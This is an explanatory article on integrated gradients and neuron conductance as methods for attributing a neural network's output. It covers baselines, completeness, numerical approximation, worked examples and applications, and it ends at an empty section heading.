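# Integrated gradients and neuron conductance: what they measure and where they mislead

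## What it means to attribute a network's output

Integrated gradients and neuron conductance are methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Integrated gradients divides the output among the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Neuron conductance divides the same amount among the hidden units inside the network. Both methods came from Google. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended the calculation to hidden units.

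Both papers address the attribution problem, which is to take a network, an input and the resulting output, and give each part a number that represents its share of the output. These numbers have practical uses. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The method attributed the grade to a few pixels that seem to be lesions, which a specialist can check. On a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, they found that the name "charles" pushed the network towards "yes/no question", an accidental association that a developer would want to know about.

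### A network as a function

Attribution methods treat a network as a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a score. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities; for text, they are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or pieces of words. A classifier produces one score per label, and an attribution concerns one of these scores at a time, often the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

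Between input and output lie layers of hidden units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A whole layer then computes

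$$h^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right), \qquad h^{(0)} = x,$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights and $b^{(l)}$ the biases. Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which one small grid of weights, a filter, slides across the image and produces a neuron's value at every position. Since all these neurons respond to the same pattern in different places, Dhamdhere and colleagues add up their shares and treat the filter as the unit of analysis. Their image network has 5,484 filters.

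Without activation functions the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and anyone could divide the output by reading off the terms. The bend in the ReLU is what makes the problem hard, and a network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to see why:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and the output is $f = 1 - h$. As $x$ increases from 0 to 1, $h$ falls from 1 to 0 and $f$ rises from 0 to 1. For larger $x$, $f$ stays at 1.

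### The gradient, and where it goes flat

The gradient of $F$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F / \partial x_i$. Each is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, even for many thousands of pixels. In a linear model the derivatives are the coefficients, and people who debug linear models routinely look at coefficient times value. Gradient times input is the natural analogue for a network and a reasonable first attempt at attribution.

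Gradient times input fails on $f$. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the input $x = 2$ with the starting point $x = 0$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between these points, and $x$ is the only input, so the increase must be attributed to $x$. But $f$ is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there.

This is saturation, where the output has stopped responding to something that matters. It probably happens in a trained classifier whenever there is already so much evidence for a label that a little more makes no difference. Sundararajan and colleagues report that in practice saturation draws gradients towards irrelevant parts of an image. They support this with a handful of pictures, including one of a fireboat, so the claim depends largely on the viewer's judgment, though the one-unit example does not. Saturation can also occur inside a network, between a hidden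 unit and the output, and conductance has to deal with it there.

The gradient can also err in the other direction, by giving an input too much credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents a related method named DeepLIFT, gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At an input of 9.99, gradient times input is 0. At 10.01, the ReLU outputs 0.01, but gradient times input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias. Increasing the input by 0.02 therefore raises its credit from 0 to about a thousand times the output.

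### Sensitivity, removal and division

The importance of a feature can mean how the output would respond to a small change from the feature's current value, what would happen if the feature were removed, or how much of the output's total change can be attributed to it. Integrated gradients and conductance address the third meaning by dividing up the total change.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example about investing. Someone's capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. If the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000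 (the paper misprints this last figure as 1,000). The second investment ranks higher by return on the next dollar, but the first ranks higher by contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

In this linear model, removal and division still agree: without the first investment the capital would be exactly 105,000 dollars lower. A ReLU is enough to separate them. Shrikumar and colleagues use what amounts to $f$ with two inputs,

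$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2),$$

at $i_1 = i_2 = 1$. Either input alone is enough to bring $y$ to its ceiling of 1.

| What one computes at $i_1 = i_2 = 1$ | Result for $i_1$ | Result for $i_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a tiny change (gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in $y$ when this input alone goes to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal share of the rise in $y$ from its value at $(0, 0)$ | ½ | ½ |

Neither input matters when judged by gradient or by removal, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. The last row gives each input half by symmetry, because the two play identical roles. Shares of 1 and 0 would also add up to the total, so dividing it requires a further rule. Much of the theory of integrated gradients concerns which rule to adopt.

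Sensitivity is the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as finding the smallest alteration to an image that will fool a classifier, but it is a poor account of why the output is what it is. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish the question sensitivity analysis addresses, "what makes this image more/less a car?", from the more basic question, "what makes this image a car?" The usual sensitivity scores are squared derivatives. Their sum is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point rather than its value. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found the same problem in a regression model, where the plain gradient gave three features with linear effects a score close to one throughout, although their actual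 contributions depended on their values.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats removal-based explanations as one class of methods, which differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the effect. Removal has the appeal of an experiment, since one takes something away and measures how much the output changes. But the result depends on how much one removes at a time. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares, the main subject stood out only with the larger squares, presumably because small ones left enough of it visible to keep the score high.

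Removing part of a network can also mislead because the remaining parts may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which knocking out one attention layer, a layer that passes information between words, led another to increase its effect. Removal alone therefore does not show which of the two was responsible for the original output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns more generally about ablation, the practice of switching a component off to see what it does: when later components adjust, the measured effect can understate the component's importance. Attribution avoids this problem by leaving the network intact, but it never tests what the network does without the component.

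Some of the well-known disagreement among explanation methods arises because they compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey also separates attribution from causal claims about the world. For example, attributing a customer's low insurance premium to a long credit history describes how the model calculated that premium, not whether a longer history makes anyone a safer driver.

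### The baseline as a stand-in for absence

Any division of a change needs a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to the way people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened in the absence of the cause. A network has no setting for "this pixel is absent", so they choose a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to play that part. An attribution is then a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that depends on both the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients has the property of completeness, which means that the numbers account for the whole difference between the two outputs:

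$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n = F(x) - F(x').$$

In the small network, the attribution to $x$ depends heavily on the choice of baseline. With the input at 2, $x$ receives an attribution of 1 if the baseline is 0, 0.5 if the baseline is 0.5, and 0 if the baseline is 1, where $f$ has already reached its maximum. The network, input and output are the same in all three cases.

A hidden unit's reference value is its activation when the network runs on the same baseline $x'$. In $f$, the hidden unit $h$ is 1 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 0 at $x = 2$. The output rises by as much as $h$ falls, so the drop in $h$ accounts for the whole rise in $f$, and the hidden unit gets an attribution of 1. Its activation at the input is zero, which on its own would suggest that the unit contributed nothing. Activation also doesn't show the direction of a unit's influence, as Dhamdhere and colleagues note, because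 a ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, even when its influence on the score is negative.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself and can be read largely without reference to the baseline. The baseline should also carry no signal. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but using the altered photograph as a baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text. The zero embedding is not a valid text input, but they defend it on the grounds that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero.

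Shrikumar and colleagues leave more of the choice of baseline to the user, who should ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?". For handwritten digits on a black background, they use an all-black image. For DNA, they use the background frequencies of the four letters or average the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey also list the average input, a random training example and a blurred version of the image as common choices. None of these baselines strictly represents absence, and each gives the attribution a slightly different meaning.

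### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

So far, "feature" has meant one of the input numbers. Researchers who study the insides of networks also use the word for a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the fact that a text is in French. This second sense has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions and advise against committing to one too early. They think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which may or may not line up with a single neuron. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features, such as animal faces and car bodies, is called polysemantic. Conductance gives its shares to units, so a large share for a polysemantic unit doesn't show which of its features contributed.

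Superposition is a proposed explanation for why a neuron responds to several features. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero, so it works well for rare features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that when there are many more features than neurons, the average neuron has to respond to more than one.

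A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features have a neuron each and we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the neurons carry $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons now respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the feature directions are still at right angles and rotating back recovers both features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that random starting weights also sometimes assign two features to one neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap even when the network has neurons to spare.

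## How integrated gradients are computed

If a model's output levels off somewhere between the baseline and the input, the gradient at the input misses the changes that came before that point. Integrated gradients (IG) therefore averages the gradients at many points between the two. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier preprint on the method, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) measured how common this levelling off was in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from zero up to its actual value. The score for the top label levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

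One of their photographs showed a reflex camera, but most pixels with large gradients lay to its left or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classification didn't depend on them. In the darker copies, where the score was still climbing, the largest gradients lay on the camera itself, and IG includes those gradients too.

### The formula

For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution to feature $i$ as

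$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight path. At $\alpha = 0$ the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the input, and at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. With a black baseline, the points on the path are copies of the photograph that get brighter as $\alpha$ increases.

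The partial derivative is the slope of the score with respect to feature $i$ at that point. Since $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the path. The factor in front is the feature's distance from its baseline value. An attribution is this distance times the average slope, so it has the same units as the score. If $F$ is a probability, the attributions are amounts of probability. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so IG reduces to the coefficient times the difference from the baseline.

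### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from a short calculation. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at position $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating each term on the right from 0 to 1 gives the attribution to one feature. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the integral of the left side, so

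$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The score has to be continuous, but the gradient may be undefined at isolated points of the path, such as the bend of a ReLU, because isolated points don't affect an integral. The same derivation works for any smooth path between the same two endpoints, so justifying the straight path requires axioms beyond completeness.

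Because the attributions are additive, one can also sum them over groups of inputs, such as the three colour channels of a pixel or the numbers in a word's embedding. The 2016 preprint gives an example in which a small language model was given "the shareholders claimed more" and assigned the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307. The attributions were −0.181 for "the", −0.136 for "shareholders", 0.189 for "claimed" and 0.661 for "more", which total 0.532. The plain gradients were all smaller than 0.006 in size, and the one for "more" was slightly negative. The attribution for "more" was larger than the whole prediction because two other words had negative attributions, so it is risky to read attributions as percentages.

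### Three examples by hand

The saturating function from the background section, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. From baseline 0 to input 2, the path spends half its length on the slope and half on the flat part, so the average slope is ½. The distance is 2, and

$$\mathrm{IG} = 2 \times \tfrac12 = 1,$$

which is the whole rise in the output. With an input of 10, the average slope would be 1/10 and the attribution would again be 1. An attribution of 1 means that moving $x$ from the baseline to its present value raised the output by 1. It doesn't mean that the output is still responding to $x$, or that $x$ had to go as far as it did.

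For the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the slope with respect to each feature is the value of the other one. The path from baseline $(0, 0)$ runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, so both slopes equal $\alpha$ and average ½. Each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of ½. But neither feature produces half of the output by itself, since the product is 0 whenever one of them is 0. The function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ gives the same attributions at the same input and baseline, even though each feature does contribute half on its own there. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that attributions cannot represent an interaction, for example when a molecule binds only if certain atoms and certain bonds occur together.

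If the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$, the path runs through $(1, \alpha)$. Now $x_1$ gets 0 because it has the same value at the baseline and at the input, while $x_2$ has a slope of 1 throughout and gets 1. The total is still $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$. The attribution to $x_1$ is 0 even though the function depends on it, since setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a black pixel gets 0 relative to a black baseline, even if the network's output depends on that pixel being black.

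The last example concerns the sign. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, where the slope is $2x = 1$.

- From baseline 0, the slope along the path rises from 0 to 1 and averages ½. The distance is 0.5, so the attribution is $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$.
- From baseline 1, the slope falls from 2 to 1 and averages 1.5. The distance is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so the attribution is $-0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.75$.

Both numbers are correct, since $f(0.5)$ is 0.25 higher than $f(0)$ and 0.75 lower than $f(1)$. The slope is positive everywhere on both paths except at 0, so increasing $x$ would increase the output in either case. The second attribution is negative only because the baseline is larger than the input. Someone who read −0.75 as "this feature pushes the output down, so reduce it" would get the direction of the effect wrong. Because of problems like this, Sarpong and Commey want every published attribution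 to come with its assumptions, including the baseline and the path.

### The calculation in practice

Nobody can write down the integral for a large network, so the computer replaces it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The procedure is as follows:

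1. Choose the score to explain and the baseline.
2. Build the $m$ intermediate inputs, for example $m$ copies of a photograph at increasing brightness.
3. Run the network on each one and compute the gradient of the score with a backward pass.
4. Average the gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the baseline.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If they differ too much, increase $m$ and repeat.

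This takes about $m$ times as much computation as a single gradient, although the intermediate inputs can go through the network in batches. With $m = 1$, the only point is the input, and if the baseline is zero, the formula becomes gradient times input. For the saturating function this gives 0, as before. If the slope at the bend counts as zero, five steps give 0.8, twenty give 0.9, forty give 0.95 and a hundred give 0.98.

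Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which they described as highly nonlinear. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation describes a widely available implementation that defaults to 50 steps and the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points unevenly so that fewer are needed when the gradient changes smoothly. If the user provides no baseline, the software uses zeros, so a user can get an attribution without considering what the input is being compared with. On request, the software also returns the gap from step 6, called the "convergence delta", for each input example.

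### What a matching total leaves open

One number per example cannot show whether each attribution is accurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the total equals the numerical error in the path integral after summing over all features. Errors in individual attributions can therefore cancel. A small function shows how badly this can go:

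$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2, \qquad \text{from } (0,0) \text{ to } (1,1).$$

Along the path the two slopes are $2\alpha$ and $2 - 2\alpha$. Both average 1, so the exact attributions are 1 and 1. A calculation with a single step uses only the slopes at the end of the path, which are 2 and 0, and returns attributions of 2 and 0. These sum to the correct total of 2, so the check passes. With $m$ steps the attributions are $1 + 1/m$ and $1 - 1/m$. They get closer to the exact values as $m$ grows, but their sum is 2 for every $m$, so the check never detects the error.

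A more direct test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies IG to networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, uses both checks. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, the attributions from four steps correlated well with those from eight, although the gap in the total still varied considerably at four steps. Both results can hold because correlation ignores any common scaling, so a map can have the right pattern but the wrong total. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an output change among routes through a network and also checks the parts separately from the total. With 8 steps, the fewest tried, the total was off by less than 1%. The researchers compared the individual contributions with their values at 512 steps and found that at 64 steps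 the errors were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution.

Using more steps brings the attributions closer to the exact integral, but it doesn't show that the integral divides the output correctly among the inputs. For the product $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The reverse order swaps these values, and the straight path attributes ½ to each input. All three pairs sum to 1, the change in the output, so they all pass the completeness check. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that complete methods, including IG, can mislead about how a model would respond to a change.

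### Early applications and what followed

Sundararajan and colleagues first compared IG with plain gradients on photographs. In the 2016 preprint they used 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. IG placed a larger fraction of the attribution inside the boxes than plain gradients did for 82 of the images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They cautioned that a network may legitimately use the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly, and admitted that they relied heavily on looking at the pictures. By 2017 they had concluded that none of the tests they could think of separated a fault in the method from a fault in the network, which was their reason for turning to axioms.

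On the question classifier, the attributions mostly agreed with existing handwritten rules, such as "how many" for a numeric answer, and suggested a new one, "total number". The trigger "charles" appeared in the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", which the network correctly classed as yes/no. Because the answer was correct, a developer would have had no reason to look for the problem. One question can't show how strongly the name affects the network in general, but putting the name into other questions would test this. In the translation model, IG attributed the German "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning", as expected.

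Sundararajan and colleagues published a retinal photograph in which the edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. No pixel can be darker than a black baseline, so a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average along the path, not that the network classified the interior as healthy tissue.

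*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such maps help doctors. Nine ophthalmologists each read 1,804 images, either unaided, with the network's grades, or with the grades and IG maps. On patients with the disease, they were right 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with grades, and 61.5% with grades and maps. In most cases the maps added nothing to the grades. They helped mainly with poor images, uncertain predictions and some advanced cases with features that doctors often miss. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, report that the study also found that grades with maps reduced accuracy on patients without the disease.

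A hospital in Navarre, Spain, has used IG in routine screening since July 2020. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which computes IG in 20 steps, groups the resulting pixels into clusters and draws circles around suspected lesions. It does this only when the network detects disease, partly because the maps slow doctors down.

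Biswas and colleagues' own maps were less reassuring than the 2017 picture. In 23 of 32 images of moderate disease, IG highlighted exudates, fatty deposits that are a sign of the disease. But it also highlighted normal structures of the eye and spots that were probably dust or smudges on the camera lens. The network graded only about half of the test images correctly, so it may well have been using these spots. The maps alone can't show whether it was or whether IG highlighted the spots by mistake.

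The molecule example from 2017 is more convincing because the researchers could check their suspicion against the network's design. The networks predicted whether a molecule is active against a given biological target, using descriptions of its atoms and pairs of atoms. In one network, pairs joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. In another, five carbon atoms of the same molecule each received an attribution of 0.0043, although one was bonded to oxygen and another was not, a difference a chemist would expect to matter. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this network had only one convolutional layer, too few to combine the information about atoms and pairs fully. As a result, any two atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically, whatever they were bonded to.

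The network predicted well despite this flaw, so its accuracy would not have revealed it. The equal attributions suggested the flaw, and the architecture proved it. Equal attributions alone would not have been proof, because features with different roles can also get them, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do in $x_1^2 + 2x_2 - x_2^2$.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 molecule networks by hand so that each one detects a particular group of atoms. They therefore knew which atoms mattered to each network. IG was the most successful of the methods they tested, but in one molecule it gave a carbon outside the group a higher attribution than the nitrogen inside it. Zeroing an atom's features in these networks has the same effect as deleting the atom, so an unsuitable baseline probably doesn't explain this result. The researchers then built a network that still detects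 its group reliably but for which IG spreads the attribution across the whole molecule.

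## How conductance extends attribution to hidden units

Integrated gradients divides a change in the output among the inputs, but it doesn't show which hidden units carried each input's effect. Conductance shows this for one hidden layer at a time by splitting each input's attribution among the layer's units. Dhamdhere and colleagues give formulas for this split and informally describe a unit's conductance as the flow of attribution through it.

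### Two formulas from the chain rule

A hidden layer with units $h_1, \dots, h_m$ cuts the network in two. The lower part computes the activations $h(x)$ from the input, and the upper part $G$ computes the score from the activations, so that $F(x) = G(h(x))$. Since an input can affect the score only through these units, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

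Each term on the right belongs to one unit and is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with the input, multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with that activation. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call these two sides of a unit its receptive field and its projective field, terms taken from neuroscience. A unit may respond strongly to an input and still contribute nothing, because the score doesn't depend on the unit's activation.

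Integrated gradients averages the left side along the path and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value. Doing the same with the term for a single unit $j$ gives that unit's conductance for input feature $i$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where both derivatives are taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The sum over all input features is the unit's total conductance:

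$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,j}(x).$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues use "conductance" for both numbers. The first helps explain what a unit does with the input, and the second measures how important the unit is.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, label each of these numbers by its input and its unit, which amounts to a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. Adding up a row puts the chain-rule sum back together inside the integral, so the row for feature $i$ sums to $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. Each column sums to a unit's total conductance. The whole table therefore sums to

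$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is completeness for a hidden layer, and it holds for each layer separately. The conductances in each layer sum to the same change in the score, so adding conductances from different layers would count that change more than once.

The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to the input's full effect on the output only if every route from input to output runs through that layer. In many modern networks, some connections skip layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each layer adds its results to a running sum, the residual stream, which also carries everything from earlier layers. Some of the input's effect stays in that sum and bypasses the neurons of any one layer,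 so their conductances add up only to the part that passes through them.

### A network with two hidden units

A small network shows how the table works:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad F = h_1 - h_2.$$

The input is $(2, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. At the input, $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the score is 2. At the baseline, $h_1$, $h_2$ and the score are all 0.

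The path runs through $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, where $x_1 + x_2 = 3\alpha$ and $x_1 - x_2 = \alpha$. Both are positive when $\alpha > 0$, so both units stay on and all the derivatives are constant. The score has slope 1 with respect to $h_1$ and −1 with respect to $h_2$. The unit $h_1$ has slope 1 with respect to each input, while $h_2$ has slope 1 with respect to $x_1$ and −1 with respect to $x_2$. Multiplying the slopes along each route by the distance its input travels gives the table.

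| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (moves by 2) | 2 | −2 | **0** |
| $x_2$ (moves by 1) | 1 | +1 | **2** |
| Total conductance | **3** | **−1** | **2** |

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to $x_1$, which is correct for the function as a whole, since $F$ equals $2x_2$ everywhere on the path. But $x_1$ has a large effect inside the network. It raises both hidden units, and the resulting changes in the score cancel. The total for $h_2$ also combines opposite effects, because $x_1$ raises this unit while $x_2$ lowers it.

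Researchers can use the totals to pick out units and the individual entries to see what those units respond to. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this with GoogLeNet. One filter in an early layer had high conductance for several photographs with different labels, and the pixel-by-pixel conductances lay on patches of glare. Another filter highlighted red areas.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also examined a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They found three filters that had high conductance for the sentence "this is not good" and drew most of it from the words "not good". They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network and listed some on which these filters again had high conductance. Many contained negations or qualifications, with what they call "some stray errors". A separate set of filters for "not bad" gave a cleaner list. They conclude that the network has filters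 dedicated to negation. This is plausible, but the lists can't show how often a negation occurs without these filters contributing, because they include only sentences on which the filters had high conductance.

### The same total from the layer's activations

The original formula for the total requires the derivative of every unit with respect to every input at every step of the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that they limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly.

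Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total can be computed without these derivatives. Their derivation starts by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right) d\alpha.$$

On the straight path, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes as $\alpha$ increases. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is then the rate at which the unit's own activation changes:

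$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

This is a path integral over the activations of the layer. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the activations trace out a path of their own, and conductance adds up the gradient along that path. With $n$ steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th point on the way from the baseline to the input, the approximation is

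$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\right|_{x^{(k)}} \Big(h_j(x^{(k)}) - h_j(x^{(k-1)})\Big).$$

At each step, the computer records the activations, runs one backward pass to get the gradient for every unit in the layer, and multiplies each gradient by the change in activation since the previous step. In the two-unit network, $h_1$ rises by 3 with a gradient of 1, and $h_2$ rises by 1 with a gradient of −1. The products are again 3 and −1, without reference to $x_1$ or $x_2$.

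Captum uses almost the same sum for layer conductance, except that it takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. The difference vanishes as the steps get smaller. The method is still slow. On a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues needed 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, although they thought better batching would reduce the time.

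The shortcut gives only the totals. Finding how much of a unit's conductance comes from each input still requires differentiating the unit with respect to the inputs, which Captum does for one selected unit at a time. Lundstrom and colleagues devised a faster calculation for a patch of inputs, such as the face in a photograph. At each point on the path, they shift only the pixels in the patch by a small amount, measure how much each unit changes, and multiply this change by the gradient. They check the step size by confirming that the results for the patch and the rest of the image add up to the unit's total conductance.

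### Splitting a unit changes its score

Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks that give the same output for every input also give the same input attributions, even if they are built differently. Conductance also depends on how the network is built, because it divides the output among the hidden units.

Suppose that we replace $h_1$ in the two-unit network with two copies of itself. Both copies have the same incoming weights as before, but each has only half the outgoing weight:

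$$F = \tfrac12 h_{1a} + \tfrac12 h_{1b} - h_2.$$

The function is unchanged. Each copy still rises from 0 to 3, but the output's gradient with respect to each copy is now ½, so each has a conductance of 1.5 instead of 3. With four copies at a quarter of the weight, each would have 0.75. All four would rank below $h_2$ by size, although $h_2$ is unchanged and the copies' combined contribution still equals that of the original $h_1$. A low conductance can therefore mean either that a unit contributes little or that its contribution is split among near-duplicates. Adding the copies' conductances restores the 3, but in a trained network someone would first have to identify the near-duplicates.

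However, the change doesn't spread to the rest of the layer, and $h_2$ keeps its −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and similar methods lack this property. Their example is the product $x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with one hidden unit for each factor. All the methods assign ½ to each unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues then replace the second unit with two units that each compute $\sqrt{x_2}$, so the output is now a product of three activations. DeepLIFT assigns ⅓ to each, which lowers the first unit's score even though that unit hasn't changed. Conductance still assigns ½ to the first unit and ¼ to each of the new ones.

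### When the activation path bends

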